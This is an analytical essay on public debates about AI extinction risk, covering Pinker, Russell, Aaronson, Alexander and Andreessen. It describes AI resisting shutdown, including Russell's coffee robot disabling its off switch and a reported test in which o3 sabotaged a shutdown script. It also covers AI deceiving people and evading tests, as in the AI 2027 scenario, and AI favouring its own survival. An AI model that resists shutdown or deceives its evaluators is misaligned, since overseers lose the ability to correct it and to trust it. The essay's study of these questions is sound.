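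Pinker granted in 2018 that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real, so he also argued that the warnings themselves do damage. A false alarm can lead to disaster, as when American fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" helped drive the nuclear arms race, or when fear of Iraqi weapons led to the invasion of 2003. Imaginary dangers also take limited money and attention away from real ones. Talk of doom breeds fatalism too, since people who think the world is ending have little reason to give up fossil fuels. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the future looked so grim that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love.

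The survey doesn't establish much. It would matter more if these respondents agreed more often than cheerful ones did, but even then gloom might be an effect of withdrawal rather than its cause. Most people who warn about AI haven't withdrawn, either. They have founded institutes, drafted laws and lobbied governments, often annoying the critics who call them fatalists.

Pinker's argument about limited resources has a different weakness. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) pointed out that society should spend money on AI risk if the risk is serious, and whether it is serious is the point in dispute. The post also argued that a careful case for some spending does not depend on the biases Pinker described. Pinker's point about Iraq is harder to answer. Yudkowsky was later willing to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a training run, and that is the kind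 of remedy that could be worse than a false alarm.

Pinker argued against the idea of dangerous AI by separating intelligence from the desire for power. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and said that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from evolution, which left some men with a craving for power. Engineers design machines, so a machine need not inherit that craving. Pinker remarked that women are already an example of a highly advanced intelligence without it. He wrote in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

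Pinker's other argument was that stories such as Bostrom's paperclip machine refute themselves. They require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that can rearrange matter at will but can't work out what its makers meant. He said real engineers develop technology in steps and test it as they go, and he quoted Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that stay up, because they just call it building bridges.

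### Torres and Pinker

Phil Torres, a scholar of existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, went through the chapter almost line by line and accused Pinker of misrepresenting ideas, choosing evidence selectively and misquoting sources. The complaint has some basis. Russell made his bridge remark to urge AI researchers to treat safety as part of the job, as civil engineers do, because they were not yet doing so, but Pinker used it as evidence that they already were.

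Torres also denied that writers on catastrophe ignore the psychological effects of their work. In a book on the subject, Torres dwells on how valuable humanity's future could be and endorses what the economist Paul Romer calls conditional optimism, the belief that things will go well if people do the necessary work. Pinker admires the same idea, so on fatalism he and Torres differ mainly about whether particular warnings lead people to do that work or to give up.

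In January 2019 Torres took the criticism to *Salon*, in an article that ended by inviting readers to look for other errors in the book, "perhaps intentionally concealed". The biologist Jerry Coyne published Pinker's reply on his blog as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Pinker began by saying that Torres was trying to make a career of warning people about AI, and that a book dismissing the danger threatened that career. This offers a motive for the criticism but doesn't address whether the quotations were accurate, though Torres had invited a reply about motives by hinting at dishonesty.

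A sympathetic commenter on *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers), praised Torres for tracing quotations to their sources but thought the essay too harsh to persuade anyone. The commenter counted Pinker as "(mostly) on our side".

Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, defines an "existential mood" as a public mood that arises from the answers people take for granted to questions about whether humanity can die out, how probable that is, how soon it could happen and by what means. This reverses Pinker's account, in which people's moods explain their beliefs about extinction. If Torres is right, a dark mood could be a reasonable response to what people have learned about bombs, germs and machines, and a critic would have to dispute the beliefs themselves.

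### A danger that needs no lust for power

Russell gave the main answer to Pinker's point about dominance, most fully in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and the two debated it on a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020. Russell agrees that a machine would have no human-like ambition, but he thinks the danger arises from a badly specified goal.

First, people give a machine an objective that covers only some of what they care about, because nobody can write down everything that matters. Second, the machine looks for the action that scores best, and its score doesn't drop when it sacrifices something the objective leaves out. Russell noted in 2014 that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

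An invented example shows why the machine's power matters. A machine divides 100 units of land between a factory and all other uses, and human welfare equals the product of the two shares. The best division is 50 and 50, which gives a welfare of 2,500. But the designers reward the machine only for the factory's share. A weak machine that can move just 5 units from the best division will choose 55 and 45, and welfare falls to 2,475, a 1 percent loss that may go unnoticed. A strong machine that can move all the land will choose 100 and 0, and welfare falls to zero. The objective is equally wrong in both cases, but it does far more harm when the machine can act on it fully.

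The third step concerns the off switch, which Russell illustrates with a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. If it expects to succeed 95 times in 100 with a working switch and 99 times in 100 without one, disabling the switch serves its objective better, even if it has no fear of death. Money, computing power and influence also help with almost any objective. AI safety researchers call this tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps instrumental convergence. From outside, the resulting behavior could look just like a lust for power.

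Pinker's own premise that intelligence and goals are separate supports part of this. If he is right, a very intelligent machine won't automatically have good goals any more than it will have domineering ones. A clever machine would understand what its makers meant, but its training might not make it act on that understanding. Similarly, a tobacco executive may understand that customers want to live long lives and still sell them cigarettes.

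Critics can also dispute the argument's conditions. In an *Artificial Intelligence* review of the case for catastrophe, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) present power-seeking as likely only "under certain assumptions". AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets the case out in stages and looks for weaknesses. For the case to hold, the machines must be more capable than people and must pursue goals, and most of those goals must be bad. A system that answers questions and then stops would gain little from disabling its off switch, but one that works for months towards a distant goal would gain more. So Pinker could grant every step of Russell's reasoning and still make the empirical claim that companies won't build the second kind of system, or won't let it run unsupervised.

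Russell also proposed a remedy, which counts against reading him as a fatalist: building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine estimates that a planned action has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Going ahead yields 6 minus 4, or 2 units of good on average. If the machine lets a person who knows the answer decide, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, and the average rises to 6. The uncertain machine therefore does better by letting people switch it off. The scheme depends on the person judging well and on the machine staying uncertain, because a machine that is sure it is right gains nothing by asking.

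In a 2022 debate, Pinker still listed among his opponents' mistakes the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers discuss their work, were dismayed that a writer they admired had not taken in instrumental convergence after years of debate. One wondered whether he had never read a good introduction.

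The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who later wrote "Coffeepocalypse", argued in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that it is too easy to find a resemblance between a fear and the people who hold it. He was answering a different critic, who had interpreted fear of AI as Silicon Valley's fear of its own ruthlessness. Alexander wrote that one could use the same method to show that physicists invented black holes because star physicists suck up all the money that ought to go to the humanities.

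### The debate with Aaronson

In June 2022 the main question changed from what a machine would want to how capable it could become. Pinker's opponent was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had helped with *Enlightenment Now*. Aaronson had praised the book highly in his *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, where he said the worst factual error he found was the misspelling of his own name in the preface.

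Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were then arguing about language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. They disagreed about whether larger successors to OpenAI's GPT-3 would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson described the emails that followed. Pinker, Marcus and two others were generally more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) reports a second round in July, about whether "superintelligence" means anything. Pinker held that every intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others.

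Aaronson's change of view is hard to explain as a matter of mood. In June 2022 he announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. He later explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* why he was still not "fully on board" with the standard story of doom. In 2025, after reading a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for that story, he wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they had seen further ahead than he had and that he ought to update his views. AI systems changed considerably over those years, but his temperament presumably did not.

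### Letters in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, warnings from people inside the AI companies reached a wide audience. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied to a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said on television that humans might not be here in five years. Pinker criticized such claims on social media. On 20 September, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate anywhere, at any time, with money on the result.

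Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying he would "delope", the duellist's term for firing into the ground. He wrote that formal debates reduce a complex question to two sides, reward clever put-downs and are won by whoever has more friends in the hall. He had taken part in only one, which opened with Malcolm Gladwell calling his hair effeminate. He apologised for any offence, said he greatly admired Alexander, and gave his reasons for doubting an AI catastrophe.

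Alexander's reply of 6 October, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), was less friendly. He agreed that debates are a poor way to find the truth and joked that he had wanted one because duelling is illegal in California. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", but promised to answer Pinker's arguments before impugning his honour, and took them in order.

On 23 November Pinker published a much longer rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026). It opened with the end of the world as told in *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander had co-written in April 2025. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to be safe while it cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons once the remaining humans get in its way. Pinker titled his first section "Really? Really?", the question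 Alexander had said he would like to ask Pinker on a stage after reading each of Pinker's sentences back to him.

The dispute centers on four of Pinker's arguments: that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, that a machine has no drive for power, that AI would depend on people for its chips and electricity, and that nobody can calculate the odds of extinction.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

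Pinker says people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and then extend the scale to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks the scale is imaginary, since any system solves some problems better than others and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Other critics share the objection. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* names the belief that intelligence is objectively measurable as the first pillar of the case for doom, and calls the pillars mostly or entirely false.

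Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He said he needed nothing more philosophical than that. He also cited evidence from psychology that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and across species. The AI systems that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

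The studies of *g* prove less than the comparison of AI systems, because a factor that describes how rats differ from one another may not describe how a rat differs from a computer. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania published emails in which he and Pinker had already discussed whether arguments about *g* apply to AI at all. The pattern among AI systems has a simpler explanation, since each generation is larger than the last and has learned from more material of every kind. That explanation is still enough for Alexander's argument. If developers can improve most abilities at once by adding computing power and data, the separate mechanisms Pinker has in mind will improve together, whether or not one word covers them all.

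Pinker's point about experiment is stronger than Alexander's short answer suggests. Alexander mentioned that an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a machine can do mathematics entirely on a computer. Designing a working weapon or factory takes physical trials, which are slow and usually need people. The need for experiment would therefore slow a superintelligence and might give people a chance to notice what it was doing. It would not keep the machine below the human level, because human scientists need experiments too. Alexander's argument depends only on a machine being better than people at most things that matter, not on its being omniscient.

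*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's attempt at responsible scepticism, separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. On direction, Pinker has a poor record. Alexander traced it from 2019, when the current model was GPT-2. In 2022 the two disagreed about whether larger models would solve a sum that tripped up early ones, which asked how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that they would, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do it. In a 2023 interview with the *Harvard Gazette*, Pinker noted that current systems could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander printed this quotation above a chart of AI progress since then.

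If failed predictions count against people who warn, they must also count against people who reassure. Each time Pinker was wrong, he had taken the current model's mistakes as a sign of where the technology would stop. His errors don't show that AI will harm anyone. Alexander admits that progress will level off eventually, but he claims that nobody has given a good reason for it to level off just below human ability, and Pinker's examples turned out not to be such reasons.

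### Wanting power, and being able to do without people

In the 2026 exchange, the dispute about dominance continued along the lines Russell had laid down. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins (2026) reports Alexander as holding that a machine can have goals beyond what its builders intended. Her Rand replies that a machine wants nothing and was built to please. But a system trained to please people may learn to do whatever earns their approval, and deceiving them is sometimes the easiest way to earn it. Training for approval therefore doesn't settle what the system will do when nobody is checking.

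Some AI developers think a dangerous AI need not be hostile, though sceptics often assume it must be. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who expected natural selection to favour AI systems that put their own survival first. He thought these systems would be too powerful, not that they would actively hate humans.

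Pinker also takes reassurance from the fact that computers depend on people to make their chips and generate their electricity. Alexander's answer, in Robbins's summary, is that people will hand the power over. The dependence protects people only while they are able and willing to cut off a dangerous system, and a company that earns its income from the system, or an army that relies on it, would find that hard to do on suspicion alone. In the *AI 2027* story, the machine behaves well for as long as it needs people, and attacks only after it has covered the prairies with its own factories and solar panels. That may be far-fetched, but Pinker still has to argue that people would refuse to build those factories for it, or would notice in time.

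### Calculation or mood?

In the best-known phrase from the November essay, Pinker calls stated odds of extinction "moods with decimal points". He had made the argument at greater length in 2018, writing that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 for a rare event in a complex system is little more than a report of the speaker's confidence. He made it again on 27 November, when Shermer (2026), in the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, asked him where the precise-sounding estimates come from.

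The estimates vary widely, partly because people are estimating different things. Pinker cites two essays by Alexander that put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at one in five and one in three. In the column *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Harford also reports the first results of a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades measuring the accuracy of forecasts. In this project, AI systems make the forecasts. *Making Sense of the Death Race* gives a figure from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives one from a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics.

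| Who gave the figure | The event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| Shane Legg | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Scott Alexander | AI wipes out humanity, no date | 20% to 33% |
| More than half of the surveyed researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | At least 10% |
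| AI forecasters | AI kills about a tenth of humanity by 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| AI forecasters | AI kills about a tenth of humanity by 2050 | Under 5% |

Some of these figures contradict each other. A catastrophe that kills everyone by 2036 also kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, so the chance of the first can't be higher than the chance of the second. Hubinger puts the first above 10 percent and the AI forecasters put the second below 5, so at least one of these estimates is badly wrong. Other estimates are imprecise. Legg's two figures differ tenfold, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the technology, told the BBC both that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" and that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

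People do calculate some of these numbers, in a sense, by multiplying estimates for each step. One person might put the chance that AI far more capable than people will arrive this century at 80 percent, the chance that it will then have harmful goals at 40 percent, and the chance that it will then defeat all attempts to stop it at 60 percent, which multiply to 19 percent. Another might accept the first figure but put the other two at 10 and 30 percent, and get 2.4 percent. Although the multiplication is exact, the inputs are judgments, which is roughly what Pinker says. But the figures show the two people something they couldn't have learned from adjectives alone, that they disagree about goals and control and not about how fast AI will improve.

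Judgment also differs from mood because it can pass a test of accuracy that a mood would fail. Tetlock's method is to have people put probabilities on many single events with clear outcomes and deadlines, then check whether the things they called 20 percent likely happened about one time in five. Some forecasters do this well even though nobody can replay the events, so their numbers carry information despite being subjective.

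Harford observes that "set a deadline and wait" is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast that everyone will die. The project he describes gets round this partly by asking about smaller disasters, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, since people can observe and learn from those. In his first letter, Pinker asked whether bets shouldn't be about verifiable predictions instead of an audience's vote. Even such predictions can be hard to judge. In 2017 he bet against the astronomer Martin Rees, who had predicted that bioterror or a laboratory accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. Covid-19 killed millions, but whether Rees was right depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which nobody has settled.

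Pinker also objected to how his opponents reach their numbers. In a statement that the economist Tyler Cowen posted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he described them as starting with a few assumptions and adding one doubtful step after another until their conclusions are far removed from experience. Long chains are indeed weak. Six steps that are each 80 percent likely have only a 26 percent chance of all being true. But several separate routes to the same result make it more likely. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent. These calculations don't settle whether the case for AI risk is more like a chain or a set of routes, which depends on facts about AI.

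Pinker's description of the scenarios as preposterous is also an estimate. It implies that the chance is close to zero, and it rests on judgment just as Alexander's figure does, but it gives no number that anyone could check or dispute. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply to the 2018 chapter, argued that uncertainty about the size of a risk adds to the reason for concern. Someone who finds a 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe equally credible should act as if the chance were about 5 percent, the average of the two.

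Pinker's argument about dates is stronger. He notes that 2027 was only about six weeks away when he wrote, and that *AI 2027* had called it the single most likely year at the time of publication, with median estimates somewhat later. The arrival of 2027 will test the forecast of how fast AI improves, but it won't refute the forecast of extinction, because the killing in the story happens in mid-2030. Alexander should accept the result if it goes against him, since he held Pinker to the same standard.

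### Attacking an idea and attacking a person

On the day of the challenge, Alexander also accused Pinker of contributing to public discussion of AI mainly by making or repeating claims that people who fear AI do so because they are male, can't be trusted because they live "unconventional lifestyles", don't care about present-day harms, and are paranoid. Pinker was puzzled, and said he had never publicly criticised Alexander or called him names. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most of the scenarios, but said that attacking an idea "should not be confused with attacking a person".

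The distinction between criticising an idea and criticising the people who hold it is sound, but Pinker's record is mixed. He attacks an idea when he calls the paperclip machine preposterous or argues that intelligence doesn't bring ambition with it. But when he says that the fear projects an alpha-male psychology, he is explaining the belief by something in the believers rather than giving a reason to think the machine is safe. The charge of pessimism does the same, except that it points to the believers' gloom instead of their sex. His 2019 remark about Torres's career was plainly about a person. In the 2023 statement he said that the community worried about AI shared a "bad epistemic habit", and added "(not to mention membership)", with parts of the effective altruism movement that in his view had gone off the rails. He was criticising a way of reasoning, but the parenthesis added guilt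 by association.

Even so, the charge of dishonour is not fair as a whole. Pinker has given arguments since 2018, and Alexander acknowledged this by answering them. Alexander complains about how Pinker treats a group, while Pinker's denial is mostly about how he has treated Alexander, so both can be accurate. Alexander was not gentle either, writing that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm. Motives came up in other parts of the quarrel too. Robbins reports that Pinker called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved", and that Alexander, citing a pattern inside an AI model that is associated with pain, compared the doubters to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic.

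Other critics claimed that AI companies spread fear to raise their share price or win favourable rules. Alexander pointed out that academics with no company affiliation are as worried as company staff, and that the heads of the companies had given the same warnings before they had companies. This is the way to answer a debunking explanation, because it shows that people held the belief where the supposed cause was missing.

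### What they agree on, and what stays open

Despite the insults, Pinker and Alexander are close on policy. Pinker's first letter appeared under the line that the dangers of AI are real. Robbins noticed that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They agree about bans only for current AI, because Alexander expects that humanity will eventually have to either solve the control problem or permanently ban minds smarter than its own.

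Their remedies show what still divides them. Pinker's list includes making companies liable for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Liability is a good way to discourage accidents that leave victims who can sue, but it does nothing to prevent an accident that leaves no courts to hear a case. Limits on computing power make sense mainly to someone who expects an accident of that kind.

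Robbins, scoring as Rand, asked "Smarter at what?" about Alexander's machine, and complained that the odds meant nothing without a definition of superintelligence. The complaint applies to both men, because Pinker can always say that a new model is good at some problems and bad at others, and Alexander can always say that the next one will be better. Either could be proved wrong if there were a list, fixed in advance, of abilities that would make an AI system dangerous. It might include running a factory without human help, or winning people's trust over months while hiding a plan.

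The exchange also leaves open how anyone would learn in time that a safeguard had failed. Pinker relies on engineers who test as they go, but the machine in *AI 2027* passes its tests because it detects them. If AI systems can do this, safe and dangerous ones will both behave well during tests, and good results will not distinguish them. Pinker would need tests that a deceptive system could not detect, and Alexander would need to say what result, if any, would persuade him that a system was safe.

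## Marc Andreessen's 2023 essays and the optimists who disagreed

Marc Andreessen helped write the first popular web browser in the early 1990s, and in 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z, which invests heavily in AI. In two essays in 2023 he made all three versions of the charge, treating fear of AI as a mood, as the latest false alarm and as hostility to human life. He also accused people who slow AI down of killing those it would have saved. Some of the best replies came from people who share his enthusiasm for technology.

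### Baptists and Bootleggers

On 30 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A week later a16z published Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen addressed five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful speech, take all the jobs, worsen inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He accepted only the last, and added that the greatest risk was China winning the AI race.

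Andreessen sorted the people calling for regulation into two groups before he considered their arguments. "Baptists" sincerely believe that new rules will prevent disaster. "Bootleggers" expect to profit from the rules. He meant the heads of AI companies who want the government to approve a few firms and shut out start-ups. He said anyone who takes a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger too. In his view the Bootleggers always win, as when the big banks grew bigger after the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

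The terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" come from the economist Bruce Yandle, who was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he described the pair in 1983. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he recalled joining a federal office in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected companies to hate the costly ones, but found that some were afraid he would get rid of them. His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers like them because their legal competitors have to shut. Andreessen moved the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s. Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone.

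Yandle also wrote that bootleggers can be spotted by their interest in the details of a rule, since they want less competition, not less drinking. When the government protected the northern spotted owl in the 1990s, the timber company Weyerhaeuser stopped logging on 320,000 acres, but the same policy closed more than five million acres of federal forest and sharply raised lumber prices. The company's quarterly profit rose 81 percent. That profit is a good reason to examine how officials wrote the rule, but it isn't evidence about whether the owl was in danger, which people find out by counting owls. Andreessen partly concedes this when he says that Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

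His suspicion was reasonable in June 2023. Three weeks earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems, and an expensive licence would suit a rich company. But Yandle's telltale sign is a rule that falls harder on newcomers than on established firms, and not all later laws fit that description. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The theory also fits salaried researchers badly, because restricting AI companies doesn't bring them customers. It may bring them grants, which is an ordinary conflict of interest. Andreessen has one too, since his firm makes more money if regulation stays light.

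### The toaster and the cult

One of Andreessen's two arguments against the idea that AI will kill people is that it commits a category error. He says AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. It isn't alive, so it has no goals, and it won't come to life any more than a toaster will. Russell had already answered this point with his example of a coffee-fetching robot, which protects its off switch without any fear of death because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay page by page, contrasted the argument with Andreessen's promise, a few pages earlier, that every child would have a tutor who is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". Andreessen later predicts that AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world", which would make it matter a great deal whether people stay in control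 of it.

The second argument is that the fear is unscientific, because nobody says what would falsify it or how we would know that danger was near. This was a fair complaint about a lot of writing in 2023, and researchers have since made some progress on it. In 2025 Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems, warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through, and told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. This is relevant even if o3 was neither alive nor frightened. Its training had probably rewarded it for finishing tasks, which it couldn't do if the computer shut down. The result is a long way from extinction, but people can repeat the test on each new model and see whether the number goes up.

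After calling the believers unscientific, Andreessen turned to their motives. He wrote that people who build AI and warn about it are boasting of its importance, that others "are paid to be doomers", and that the rest belong to a cult. He quoted an encyclopedia definition of millenarianism and added explanations in square brackets, equating the "fundamental transformation of society" with the arrival of AI.

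Andreessen's comparison of AI fears to millenarianism depends on the terms he inserted in brackets. Millenarians expect a purified world after the disaster, and for that part of the comparison he wrote "AI bans". But a ban on training large AI systems would leave the world much as it was in 2022 rather than purify it. He also said that some of the people who built the technology shared these fears because the cult had pulled them in. This explanation can't be proved wrong, because it counts every expert who comes to agree as another recruit. He had just criticized his opponents for making claims that couldn't be proved wrong.

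### The manifesto

The second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), appeared on 16 October. It is a long series of short declarations about growth, markets, energy and intelligence. Much of it restates Julian Simon's ideas, and it lists him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism along with David Deutsch, Virginia Postrel and Pessimists Archive. Andreessen thinks technology can solve any material problem and that the planet could support 50 billion people.

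In the next section, on enemies, Andreessen says society has endured a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against "technology and against life". He lists twelve names for it, starting with "existential risk". Several of the others come from environmentalism, such as "sustainability", "de-growth" and the United Nations' development goals. Some come from business, including stakeholder capitalism and ESG (environmental, social and governance standards). "Tech ethics" and "trust and safety", the usual name for the teams that moderate online content, come from the technology industry. The list also includes risk management and the precautionary principle.

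Andreessen says many of the ideas he opposes come from Communism. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but also that the people who hold these ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a mix of resentment, bitterness and rage that has given them mistaken values. He describes "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" as a nihilistic wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death".

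The list groups together people who have little in common. Nick Bostrom, who did the most to establish the term "existential risk", hopes that humanity will settle the stars, and wants to prevent extinction partly so that it can. Many specialists in tech ethics think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Andreessen also says the precautionary principle was invented to stop nuclear power, but legal scholars usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution around 1970.

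Andreessen closes by quoting Deutsch, who says we have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open. But Andreessen treats the risk of extinction with what Deutsch calls blind optimism.

Some critics described Andreessen's views as a religion, much as he had described others as a cult. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and called it a credo for a religion of progress. Like Andreessen's cult passage, this criticism doesn't show that the beliefs are false.

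### Does slowing AI kill people?

Andreessen makes the manifesto's most serious accusation in two sentences, writing that any slowing of AI will cost lives and that letting people die when AI would have saved them is "a form of murder". He mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix.

The premise is sound but incomplete. Delaying a useful medicine does kill people, and nobody mourns them as a group. But someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe has to weigh those deaths against the ones a delay might prevent. Let *L* be the number of lives a year that advanced AI would save, *d* the length of the delay in years, *N* the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and *r* the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of that catastrophe. The delay causes *L* × *d* deaths and prevents *r* × *N* on average, so it prevents more than it causes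 if *r* is greater than *L* × *d* / *N*.

About 60 million people die each year, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion. The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to lower the risk in order to break even.

| What AI would prevent each year | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Most road deaths | 1 million | 0.0125 percentage points |
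| A tenth of all deaths | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| Every death from any cause | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

Even if AI abolished death, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, so optimism about AI's benefits does not decide the matter. The size of the risk matters more. In the middle row, if the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the delay only has to lower it to 9.925 percent. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the delay has to remove three quarters of it. If the chance is zero, as Andreessen believes, no delay is worth it and his conclusion follows. The murder argument therefore works only for people who already agree with him that AI won't kill us.

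His opponents also have to assume that the extra time would make AI safer. If the careful companies stop for a year and the careless ones don't, *r* could be zero or even negative, as Max More argued against Bill Joy in 2000. Researchers may also be unable to learn how to control very capable systems before such systems exist. Most of the real disagreement about slowing down is therefore about *r*, which neither essay discusses.

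Andreessen's example of nuclear power suggests a better version of his case. He thinks that abandoning the large-scale building of reactors was perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime, and the example shows that caution can last for decades. If a one-year pause has a 5 percent chance of turning into a fifty-year one, the expected delay is about three and a half years, and the break-even point in the middle row rises from 0.075 to 0.26 percentage points.

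Waiting is also justified only as long as it keeps bringing enough benefit. If AI would prevent every death and the risk is 10 percent, even removing the whole risk would justify a delay of at most about thirteen years. These are good arguments against an indefinite halt, but they don't show that a short one is murder.

Other adjustments favour delay. Some of the life-saving uses Andreessen mentions, such as safer cars, don't need the most advanced systems. Deaths also differ in the years of life lost, since a patient cured at 75 might gain ten years while the average person alive today would lose more than forty. The table also leaves out people not yet born, whom Bostrom counted in a 2003 paper on the losses from delaying technology. He agreed that delay is enormously wasteful, because a civilization spread across the stars could support so many lives. But he calculated that cutting the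 risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Few people accept that figure as a guide to policy, since it gives overwhelming weight to people who may never exist. Still, Bostrom, a philosopher of existential risk, had calculated the losses from delay twenty years before Andreessen accused such people of ignoring them.

*Murder* is the wrong word in any case, because it means intending a death. If raising the expected number of deaths were enough, a company that added a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction to release a product sooner would have murdered eight million people. *The technology bucket error*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone can give AI a 90% chance of turning out wonderfully and still think the remaining 10% risk is too high, because a bad outcome would be so hard to undo.

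### Accelerationists and "decels"

Accelerationism is the position that AI should be developed as fast as possible. Andreessen defines it more broadly, as deliberately driving technology forward so that growth never stops. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the British philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s described capitalism as a process slipping out of human control and welcomed this. But Andreessen disagrees with Land, saying that the machine works for us and may be the most pro-human thing there is. Some other accelerationists would accept or welcome AI replacing humanity.

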